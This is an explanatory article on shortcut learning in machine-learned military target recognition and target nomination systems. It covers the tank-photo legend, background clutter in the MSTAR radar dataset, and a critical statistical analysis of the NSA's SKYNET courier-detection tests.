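# Shortcut learning in machine-learned target recognition and target nomination systems

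## What shortcut learning is and how targeting systems learn

Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier relies on something that merely accompanied the intended object in its training examples. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. For example, a classifier meant to recognise tanks may respond to the ground the tanks stood on. Its test scores can be excellent, because the test images usually show tanks on the same ground, but it fails when the tanks are on different ground.

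Shortcut learning matters in at least two kinds of system in which armed forces use learned classifiers. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects and identifies military objects in radar, infrared or video data. Target nomination systems rank or propose people, buildings or sites as possible targets for a human to approve. Researchers can test radar classifiers on public images, and *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) recounts measurements of how far some of them depend on the ground around the vehicle. The makers of nomination systems publish almost no test data. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from leaked documents and press interviews, and much of the rest is inference.

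### Rules that pass the test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of actual use, and this is the usual definition. The definition works by elimination. Many of the rules a classifier could implement do not fit the training examples. Others fit those examples but fail on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting. Of the rules that pass both checks, some keep working when the data change in a systematic way, and those that fail are shortcuts.

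Developers rely heavily on testing a model with examples it has not seen. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice, in which data scientists split the collected data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Because the split is random, both parts share the same features, including accidental ones from how the data was collected. If every tank in the collected data stands on gravel, so does every tank in the test set.

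Geirhos and colleagues show the effect with a toy experiment. They trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the layout changed. At least three rules would have worked on pictures with the original layout: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data indicated which rule the designers intended. The choice of network also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have used position in this way.

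Shortcut learning also happens outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

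A feature such as the token is a spurious correlate because it goes with the label in the collected data but is not part of what makes something a case of pneumonia, or a target. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) stress that such links tend to change when real-world data change. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), defines spurious correlations by their irrelevance to the task, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious. It also distinguishes two sources of these correlations. Some exist in the world, as when armoured vehicles stand near tracks and depots more often than elsewhere. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when a team photographs one vehicle type at one site in one week. Both kinds can lead to a shortcut, but a perfectly representative sample would remove only the second.

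Using context is sometimes legitimate, however. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) gives a military example in which a sensor reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. A sensible operator might revise the figure to 90% for Kiev and 0.01% for New York. The operator uses location explicitly, as separate evidence, and can disregard it if circumstances change. When a model learns location as a shortcut, location becomes part of the recognition itself, and neither the operator nor the developer can see how much it contributed to the answer.

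### From sensor to class name

In much of the research on automatic target recognition (ATR), the sensor is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground by combining echoes received along the sensor's path. Each pixel records the energy and timing of the echo, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes that users can discard the timing and keep a greyscale image of the energy. The image is noisy and geometrically distorted, and an untrained viewer can make out little in it.

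The software then narrows the scene down in stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical arrangement to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. A fast pre-screening step discards regions that obviously contain no target and passes on the rest. A discrimination step examines these regions of interest more closely and rejects false alarms from clutter, the radar return from the ground and vegetation. A classifier then assigns a category or a model to what remains. Each stage requires more complex computation than the last, according to *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), so it makes sense to discard most of the scene early.

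The classifier receives an image chip, a small crop with the candidate object in the middle and a margin of clutter around it. MSTAR, the public American data set on which most academic work in this field has relied for three decades, contains chips of this kind. The developers know which vehicle stood at each spot and attach its name to the chip as the label. During training, the software compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the network's internal weights to make the correct label more probable. The network processes the margin along with the vehicle, and no instruction marks where the vehicle ends.

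In operation, the classifier gives each class it was trained on a score, and the scores usually add up to one. The system reports the highest-scoring class as the target's identity and that score as its confidence. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* lists two further steps: judging whether the result is reliable and deciding whether to fire. A shortcut enters at classification but can also corrupt the reliability judgement, because a confidence of 99% only means that similar image chips nearly always had that label in training.

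### From records to a list

A nomination system starts with records about people or places. For people, these may be call logs, message metadata, social media contacts and addresses. Software turns the records into features, which are numbers such as how often a person changes residence or how many contacts they share with someone on a watch list. A model combines the features into a score, the system ranks everyone by score, and those above a threshold go to a human reviewer. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence for the Israeli system Lavender, based on what intelligence analysts told reporters. It distinguishes target nomination from intelligence processing, in which software translates, summarises or fuses material without proposing anyone as a target. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the digital tools Israel uses in Gaza appear to depend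 on continuing surveillance of the whole population.

The threshold does not come out of the training. People set it, and lowering it produces a longer list from exactly the same model.

The two pipelines differ in how developers get training data. The developer of a tank classifier can park a tank in a field and photograph it. A nomination system needs examples of the kind of person sought, and its developer usually has only a file of people whom an intelligence service has already identified, plus a large population whose status nobody has established. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabeled learning. The known cases are the ones the service found, so whatever brought them to its attention will be common among them. If the service found its suspects mainly by watching certain telephones, the habits of people with watched telephones will separate the known cases from everybody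 else. A model can score well on a test of randomly held-out cases by learning those habits.

Human review is the last step, and it is easier to check an image than a score. An analyst can see that an image chip contains no tank, but checking a name and a score means going back to the records, often the same ones that produced the score, or finding independent information. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a separate statement on the tools in Gaza, says that no targeting decision should rest solely on the recommendation of a machine-learning tool. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system presents its recommendations may predispose people to accept them even where the decision formally remains theirs.

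### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier of this kind. Suppose a classifier must tell two equally common vehicle types apart. The vehicle's shape indicates the correct type 90% of the time, since some images are blurred or show an awkward angle. The background agrees with the label in 98% of the collected images, because the collection team kept each type at its own site, with few exceptions.

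A developer tests two classifiers on 1,000 randomly held-out images. The one that uses only shape gets 900 right, and the one that uses only the background gets 980 right, so anyone choosing by test score will pick the background classifier. At a new site, where background and label are unrelated, the background classifier is right only half the time, while the shape classifier is still right 90% of the time.

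Using both cues gives a classifier no more protection here than using the background alone, provided the two cues err independently of each other. The odds that the background cue is correct are 49 to 1, against 9 to 1 for the shape, so the combined classifier follows the background whenever they disagree and gives the same answers as it would from the background alone.

| Classifier | Random held-out test | New site |
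|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90% | 90% |
| Background only | 98% | 50% |
| Best combination of both on the collected data | 98% | 50% |

The combined classifier's confidence figures are also unreliable at the new site. When the cues disagree, it reports about 84% confidence (odds of 49 to 9), which is accurate on the collected images. At the new site, the cues disagree in half the images, and the classifier is right in only one in ten of those, because it is right only when the shape cue is wrong. When the cues agree there, it reports 99.8% confidence but is right nine times in ten.

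The held-out test contained evidence of the shortcut, because the background classifier got all 20 images with a misleading background wrong. But a developer would see this only by sorting the test images by background, which requires already suspecting the background. Collecting ten times as many images at the same two sites would not change the 98% score. Geirhos and colleagues make the same observation about very large data sets in general, and advise against crediting a system with a higher ability when a shortcut would explain its score.

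### Why training favours the easy cue

The example could look rigged, since the background is the better predictor in it. Ordinary training favours whatever lowers the average error on the labelled examples, and a cue that is right 98% of the time lowers it more than one that is right 90% of the time. It is harder to say what a model will learn when the real feature is enough to classify the examples without the background.

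Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They built artificial data in which one input always gave the right label and another, the shortcut, gave it 90% of the time. They made the shortcut input ten times larger in scale, to imitate a cue that is easy to pick up, and added 298 inputs that were only noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy on the test data stayed below 40%, worse than guessing, even though the first input alone was enough to classify every example correctly.

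Their explanation concerns the margin, which is how far an example falls on the correct side of the model's dividing line. With the standard loss, training moves a model of this type towards the smallest weights that give every example a minimum margin. When the shortcut feature has a large scale, small weights on it are enough for most examples. The model can then fit the remaining tenth by memorising their noise, which does not help on new data. Loss functions that push all margins towards the same value removed the dependence on the shortcut in the linear case and reduced it on several image and language tasks. The dependence therefore comes partly from the training method, which developers can change.

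Learning one cue also slows the learning of the other. If the network in the two-vehicle example has already learned to assign 98% probability to the vehicle type the background suggests, its remaining error is 0.02 on the 98% of images where the background is right and 0.98 on the other 2%. The average error is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.039. Without a background cue, the network would start from an even guess, with an error of 0.5 on every image. Because error drives further learning, the push to learn the shape cue is now about a thirteenth as strong as it would have been. A lemma in *Complexity Matters* (2024) gives the general factor as 4λ(1−λ), where λ is the share of examples on which the spurious cue is right. The lemma assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two cues, which may not hold in real networks.

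LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, dropped that assumption for a small two-layer network. In their data, the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input helps by itself, while a third input almost always agrees with the label. They prove that the network learns the third input first and exponentially fast, which suppresses learning of the true rule. Even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and zero where it does not. The proof requires the shortcut's correlation with the label to approach perfect as the number of inputs grows. For a correlation of fixed strength, they have only preliminary evidence, in which the network eventually learned the true rule but did not forget the shortcut.

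A radar classifier won't necessarily learn a shortcut. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) reports a model that reached 99.05% accuracy on MSTAR while making little use of the background, according to the paper's own measure of importance. When the researchers added noise that varied with vehicle type to the background clutter, but not to the vehicles, the same kind of model learned to rely heavily on the background and became less accurate on unaltered images.

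### Errors that are not shortcuts

Bad output from a targeting system can come from several different faults that need different remedies, but people often call all of them "bias" or "bad data".

Labels may be wrong or too broad, which causes a different fault from shortcut learning. If analysts label every heavy lorry at a depot as a missile launcher, a classifier that learns the shape of lorries perfectly will report launchers wherever there are lorries. A test at a new site would expose a shortcut, but it would not expose this fault if the same analysts labelled the new images in the same way. Finding it would require a more reliable source of information about what the vehicles are.

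A classifier that uses no spurious cue can still fail under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. For example, a classifier that relies on the outline of a tank will struggle once crews weld cages over the turrets. Colijn and Podar give the examples of changes in uniforms and in legal definitions. A change in a legal definition can alter the correct answer while the input stays the same. Distribution shift is easy to confuse with shortcut learning because a shift often reveals a shortcut. The difference is in what the classifier relied on before the shift. Pictures of caged tanks would help the classifier that relies on the outline, whereas one that relies on gravel needs pictures that break the link between tank and gravel.

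An outdated record can lead to a strike on the wrong target even when no classifier is involved. If a warehouse that an armed group used two years ago has since become a bakery and nobody has updated the entry, a strike planned from that entry would hit the bakery, even though the entry may have been accurate when it was made.

Finally, a person may write a crude proxy into a rule, for example by treating all men of military age as fighters. The rule is indefensible as a test of who is a fighter, but it is not a learned shortcut. Lawyers and commanders can read it, object to it and remove it, whereas a learned shortcut is encoded in thousands or millions of weights and has to be found by experiment.

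One of these faults can lead to another. If a hand-written rule decides who goes on a list, and the list then supplies the training labels, a classifier will learn to use anything that predicts being listed. Deleting the offending column may not help. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that learned to prefer men from past human decisions. Removing applicants' names would not have fixed this, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

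### Object type and legal status

A tank is visible in an image, and if people disagree about a blurred image, someone can go to the site and check what was there. But whether a person is a lawful target depends on a legal judgement about facts that a sensor may never record.

The basic rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) adds that, in case of doubt, a person is presumed to be a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which includes acts such as firing on troops but not sympathy or general support.

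Phone records do not contain any of this. A developer therefore has to train on a proxy label, a recorded category that stands in for the property that matters, such as "listed by intelligence as an operative". A classifier trained this way can at best reproduce the list. Direct participation depends on particular acts at particular times, while a score based on months of calls and movements describes a pattern of life. The score also does not settle the question of doubt. A person who scores 0.9 may strongly resemble people on the list, but could still be a fighter, a relative of one, or someone who bought a used phone.

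The usual experiments for catching a shortcut are also much harder to run on personal records. With a radar chip, a researcher can separate the vehicle from the clutter and test the classifier on each alone, but a personal record can't be divided this way. Contacts, addresses and calling habits are all surroundings, like the clutter, yet some of them may still be real evidence in a particular case. To find out which, a tester would need a sample of people, including some the system scored low, whose status is known from sources other than the surveillance that produced the list. Assembling that sample means investigating each person individually, which is slow, especially during a war.

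## The tank story and the first measured case, to 2005

The best-known example of shortcut learning is a story about tanks. In the version that opens Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the US Army wanted a neural network that could find camouflaged tanks in photographs. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It classified the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it on its own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

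The story as told here describes a shortcut in the strict sense, but it probably never happened. Lecturers, textbook writers and journalists have repeated it for more than thirty years.

### A story without a source

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story printed between 1992 and 2017 and found that almost every detail varies. The tanks are in the sunny pictures in some versions and in the cloudy ones in others. In a 2001 book on cellular automata, the network learns the time of day. In a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the story is set in the Gulf War, and the network learns to separate crisp publicity photographs of friendly tanks from blurred spy photographs of enemy ones. In another version, it distinguishes real tanks from plywood copies. Depending on the version, the researchers discover the mistake within hours, after further Army tests,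 or during a failed demonstration in front of officers.

Versions of the tank story differ even in the fault they describe. In some, the network fails on ordinary held-out photographs, which Branwen classes as overfitting.

Writers who cite anyone for the story usually cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research. In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced it as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book the same year but, as Kaufman noticed, left out the word "legend". Neither text gives a source. The book is a revision of one from 1972 that does not contain the story. Branwen found only weak evidence that the story existed before 1991, including one man's recollection of hearing it in 1984 with pigeons in place of the neural network.

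Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an account that sounds closer to first-hand knowledge in a 2011 recording, where he told two stories about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. A friend in Italy had trained one to distinguish the sheet music of Bach chorales from that of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the pages and saw that one group had single whole notes in a lower corner where the other had four quarter notes, and his friend confirmed that the machine was using this difference. He also described a perceptron at an American research institution that perfectly separated forest scenes with and without camouflaged tanks. A few hours later, he said, the researchers found that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, which left one set of pictures slightly darker, and that the perceptron was measuring the total light. He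 did not name the institution or the researchers in the tank story, or say when it happened.

### Where the story may have come from

Branwen found two leads from the 1960s, and the first is a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. It consisted of layers of threshold units. Each unit in the first layer covered a small patch of the image, added up its weighted inputs and switched on if the total was high enough. Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper on the method in 1964. In 1991, Kanal recalled that the system had worked well enough for the Army agency funding it to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure.

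The second lead is a 2013 email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed to be the origin of the story. He wrote that about fifty years earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could learn to detect tanks in a picture. At the end he said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Fredkin did not claim that anyone checked whether this was what the network had learned.

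In Branwen's reconstruction, Fredkin put his question to Kanal and Randall, who could not settle it on the spot. In this account, people in the audience repeated it as a good point about method, and after enough retellings the possible flaw was described as an actual one. Kanal's group could not answer with further results because the Army had classified them. Eventually a version reached Dreyfus, whose readers spread it.

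A difference in brightness would also have been unlikely to mislead Kanal's system, because the group prepared its photographs with a Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. In a simple form, a pixel of brightness *p* with neighbours *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* becomes 4*p* − (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). Brightening the whole picture by *k* adds 4*k* and subtracts 4*k*, so the result does not change. Such a filter would not remove shadows, which have edges, so the system could still have learned to recognise photographs taken on a sunny day. But Branwen, who says the 1964 description of the filtering is hard to follow, writes that the photographs appear to come from similar lighting conditions.

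Branwen concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told". The contradictions and the missing source support that conclusion well. The evidence linking Fredkin's question to Kanal's project is weaker. Fredkin named no speaker, and he remembered a "random net" that learned by training, whereas Kanal's group calculated its weights statistically, without iterative training. Fredkin may have heard a talk about another system. Because the Army classified the final reports, the lack of any published failure is also weaker evidence than it would be for open research. These gaps in Branwen's explanation of the legend are not evidence that the failure happened. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms and failures involving AI, nevertheless lists the story as an incident, titled "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". Its attached report consists of extracts from Branwen's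 own collection.

### Whether the failure is real anyway

Some people who tell the story doubt that it happened but do not think this matters. Neil Fraser wrote in 1998 that it might be apocryphal but illustrated the problem perfectly. In a 2003 technical report, David Gerhard said that the story was probably apocryphal but that the difficulty it describes was real.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a case from his laboratory, which Branwen reproduces. His team wanted a classifier for 54 classes of insect. The specimens sat in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. The bubbles that formed in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that influenced its answers showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich advised randomising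 the order of collection even without knowing what might go wrong. Branwen also lists a military case that involved no computer. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained anti-tank dogs on its own tanks, and in battle the dogs sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones because they recognised the fuel.

Branwen accepts that such cases occur but disputes how much they matter. Developers now routinely even out brightness before training, and they often start from a network already trained on a million photographs by many people. A heat map of the influential pixels would show if a network was ignoring the tank. Branwen cites an experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros (2011), in which a car classifier trained on one collection of photographs fell from 57% to 36% when tested on another. That is a serious loss, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars. Branwen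 adds that the problem tends to be self-limiting, because every error gives developers a new counterexample to train on.

These arguments are strongest for ordinary photographs, which are plentiful and come from many sources. Military radar images come from a few organised collections, much like Dietterich's boxes of insects. An error also becomes a counterexample only if someone discovers it, which may never happen after a strike on a vehicle far behind the front.

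### The MSTAR images

The measured evidence for target recognition begins with MSTAR, a public set of radar images. The name stands for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Sandia National Laboratories collected the images with an airborne radar, and DARPA and AFRL released them in the late 1990s. The usual selection covers ten vehicle types: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 lorry and the D7 bulldozer.

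By October 2003 AFRL had enough material to compile a list, *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004). *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* reports that accuracy on MSTAR often exceeds 95%, and asks whether images with centred targets and limited clutter can represent operational conditions.

Under the standard protocol, researchers train a classifier on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15°. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points to view the vehicle. In principle, this is a stricter test than a random split because the radar recorded the test images from a different angle.

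The training and test images are very similar. On flat ground, a vehicle's radar shadow is 3.3 times as long as the vehicle is high at 17°, the training angle, and 3.7 times at 15°, the test angle. The radar also viewed each vehicle from every side. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, list between 228 and 299 training images per vehicle, or one every 1.2 to 1.6 degrees around the vehicle if they are evenly spaced. Nearly every test image therefore has a training image taken from almost the same direction but two degrees higher.

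Their table also lists only 14 individual vehicles for the ten types: three BMP-2s, three T-72s, and one of each of the other eight. For those eight types, the classifier is tested on the same vehicle it was trained on. Even a classifier that relied only on the vehicle itself could score well by recognising one particular lorry, and the score would not show how well it recognised other lorries of the same model.

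The ground did not change between the two sets either. MSTAR shows its vehicles on grass, and each patch has its own ruts, stones and tufts, which return echoes in a fixed pattern around the vehicle. If the T-62 stands on the same patch in both sets, a classifier can identify it by that pattern as reliably as by its turret, even though the mere presence of grass cannot distinguish a tank from a bulldozer.

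Clutter also takes up most of each image chip, which measures 128 by 128 pixels. The vehicle fits in a central square of 64 by 64, and the remaining three quarters show the surroundings and part of the vehicle's shadow.

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf call this background correlation one of the data set's major flaws and note that it allows high recognition rates even when the target is absent from the scene. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains that the standard test cannot reveal the problem because the clutter in the test images matches the clutter in the training set.

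The harder tests that researchers have added, known as extended operating conditions, don't necessarily help either. The most common ones change the depression angle, the version of the vehicle, the noise, the resolution or how much of the vehicle is hidden, but none of these is defined by a change of ground.

### Schumacher's two studies

Rolf Schumacher and two co-authors demonstrated the problem in two papers. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) compared classification results on MSTAR with results on a data set from QinetiQ, a British defence company, and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) returned to the subject. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* summarises the two papers as showing that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by using the identical clutter in the training and test images. Schumacher and his co-authors warned against extrapolating from MSTAR results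 to real conditions.

This summary is a short, second-hand account written later. It omits the classifiers' names, their scores with and without the shared clutter, and the QinetiQ results. The finding implies that the methods did worse without the shared clutter, but we can't tell from the summary by how much.

Comparing two data sets would also leave some doubt about why a score was lower, because the British images may have differed from the American ones in sensor, vehicles and image quality as well as in clutter. A cleaner experiment uses the same images with one part removed. Researchers later did this with neural networks by masking the vehicle or the ground.

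The warning came from within the field. Schumacher also contributed to *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar* (Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues, 2008), the final report of a NATO group that evaluated recognition algorithms for radar images and drew on specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organisations. The warning seems to have had limited influence on everyday practice. More than a decade after it, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, still found that researchers had evaluated existing algorithms mostly on MSTAR.

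These are the earliest studies that *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* cites for the background effect, and no earlier measured case in target recognition has been found. More importantly, unlike the tank story, they have named authors and a data set that anyone can obtain, so other researchers could repeat the test. A 2026 replication found the same effect with a modern network.

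### Why older methods fell for it too

The two studies date from before deep neural networks took over radar recognition, although shortcut learning is often presented as a weakness of such networks. AFRL's list gives an idea of the methods researchers were using at the time, including correlation filters, which measure how well an image matches a stored pattern, and recognition from models of the vehicle.

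A simple method of that general kind shows how clutter can affect classification. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its training images. It compares a new image with each stored one by adding up the squared differences between their pixels, then returns the label of the closest match. It weights every pixel equally and has no training process that could give an easy cue more weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a T-62 appears at an awkward angle, and its 4,096 central pixels match a stored T-72 slightly better than the stored T-62. The difference is 2 units per pixel, which puts the T-72 ahead by 8,192. The ground around the tank matches the ground in the stored T-62 image. This clutter is fainter, so the match favours the T-62 by only 1 unit per pixel, but there are 12,288 clutter pixels. The classifier therefore answers correctly by a margin of 4,096, even though the vehicle's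 own pixels favour the T-72. If the same tank is in another field, neither stored image matches the ground, the clutter contributions cancel, and the classifier reports a T-72.

One remedy for a method like this is to crop the image to the vehicle before any comparison. Many researchers did this, or used software to trace the target's outline. But Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that they never settled on a standard crop size, so the crops may still contain differing amounts of background. Two published scores on MSTAR can therefore differ because one method recognises vehicles better or because its images include more background.

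## SKYNET: scoring phone users in Pakistan, 2012 to 2016

SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme, searched the records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan for people who moved and called like couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. Some of its test results are public because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two sets of internal slides, which The Intercept published in May 2015.

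The figures in this section come from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a June 2012 briefing on an experiment to detect couriers. The Intercept's second *SKYNET* document (2015) covers the wider programme.

### From call records to a score

The NSA obtained bulk call records from major Pakistani telecom companies. These were metadata, such as which phones were in contact, when, and through which mobile mast. Analysts calculated 80 features for each "selector", which in this experiment was a phone number paired with the identity of a SIM card. One feature was the number of different masts a phone had used, which was higher for the couriers' phones than for typical Pakistani phones. Another was the average number of incoming voice calls per day.

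Other tools in the programme looked for patterns that analysts had specified by hand, including regular visits to places of interest, overnight trips, phones that only received calls, and frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets. Analysts also asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. In the courier experiment, analysts deliberately avoided call chaining, which starts from a suspect's phone and follows its calls to other phones. They wanted to find phones that behaved like a courier's phone even if they had never been in contact with it.

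Their first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and measured how far every other phone was from that average. To catch half of the couriers, it had to flag 20% of the other phones, or 43% if it used only outgoing features.

The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of masts. Software builds each tree from a random portion of the training examples and features, and chooses the questions that best separate couriers from everyone else. Each tree classifies a new phone, and the phone's score is the share of trees that classify its user as a courier.

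The random forest had only seven courier phones to learn from. The analysts held out each of the seven in turn, trained the forest to distinguish the other six from randomly drawn Pakistani phones, and scored the held-out phone. They used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the forest flagged 0.18% of the random phones.

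To get more examples, the analysts searched Anchory, a store of intelligence reports, for those written by one NSA section and containing the word "courier". They extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones to the training data cut the false-alarm rate to 0.008%.

| Training examples | Method | False alarms when half the couriers are missed | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
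|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Seven courier phones | Distance from average, all features | 20% | Not given |
| Seven courier phones | Distance from average, outgoing features | 43% | Not given |
| Seven courier phones | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.18% | 5 |
| Seven plus phones from reports | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.008% | 21 |

### What seven phones can show

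In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published a critique of these tests by Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. He added that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was "completely bullshit" (quoted in Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*, 2016). Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* also quotes him on the usual remedy, which is to test the model on records held out from training.

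Nextgov took this to mean that the NSA had apparently not tested SKYNET on new data. That is wrong for the couriers, because the analysts held out each courier phone before scoring it. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also describes a test that starts from six of the seven couriers.

Ball's condition may still apply to the ordinary phones. The analysts used 100,000 random phones in training and 100,000 in testing, and did not record whether they were the same ones. If they were, the test understated the false alarms, because a random forest partly memorises its training examples. In the standard method, each tree trains on about 63% of the examples and, if fully grown, classifies nearly all of those correctly. Little more than 37% of the trees can therefore wrongly vote "courier" for a phone from the training set, while all of them can do so for a phone that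 was not in it.

His complaint about the small number of positives holds however the analysts split the data. With seven couriers and a threshold that misses half, the false-alarm rate is roughly the share of random phones that score above the middle courier. The extra training data cut that rate from 0.18% to 0.008%. Among 100,000 phones, that improvement amounts to about one courier phone moving from behind 180 ordinary phones to behind eight. Mean reciprocal rank, another measure in the same table, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It is usually defined as the average of one divided by each held-out courier's place in the ranking. By that definition, neither forest ranked any courier first, since a single first place among seven would give at least 1/7.

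Even seven unrelated couriers would give a very rough estimate of the detection rate. Finding four of the seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 90%, at the 95% confidence level.

These seven were probably related. In a chart that groups phones by similarity, the analysts labelled four of the courier phones "Remote Comms" and three "Local Comms", and the four remote phones appear together. They did not explain the labels or state how many people the seven phones belonged to. If one courier used two SIM cards, he could have appeared in both the training and the test data. When the analysts held out one remote phone, the forest still trained on the other three. A good score then shows that the forest can find another phone from a group in its training data, much as a good score on MSTAR shows that a classifier can recognize vehicles from its training data at almost the same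 angle. To test whether the forest could find couriers outside that group, the analysts would have needed at least to train on one group and test on the other.

The analysts also ran the forest on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 highest-scoring, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had selected them for surveillance. Fewer than one would be expected by chance. This is evidence that the ranking was far from random, but "tasked" is only a proxy label for "courier". The Intercept (2015) reports that the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The status of the other 479 phones was unknown, as is usual in positive-unlabeled learning. The analysts also did not record whether, before counting, they had removed the phones taken from reports. If they had not, some of the 21 may have been the forest's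 own training examples.

### A small error rate and 55 million phones

A false-alarm rate of 0.18% sounds low, but applied to 55 million phones it gives 99,000 false matches. The improved rate of 0.008% gives 4,400. How these compare with the correct matches depends on the base rate, the share of the whole population who really are couriers, which the slides do not give. If there are *N* couriers and the threshold catches half of them, the precision, the share of flagged phones that are correct, is

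0.5*N* / (0.5*N* + 55,000,000 × false-alarm rate).

The numbers of couriers below are assumptions.

| Couriers among the 55 million | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, nine in ten phones flagged by the better forest would belong to people who were not couriers. For half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers, the country would have needed 8,800 of them. The assumption that the random sample contained no couriers makes little difference here, because a sample of 100,000 phones would include about two couriers if there were 1,000 in the country.

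Nextgov estimated that about 99,000 people might have been mislabelled. That would be right if the NSA had flagged every phone above the tested threshold and every phone belonged to a different person. The slides show that the analysts instead looked at the top 100 and top 500. A shorter list contains fewer innocent people but also misses more couriers, and the analysts had no independent way to tell how many of the 500 were couriers.

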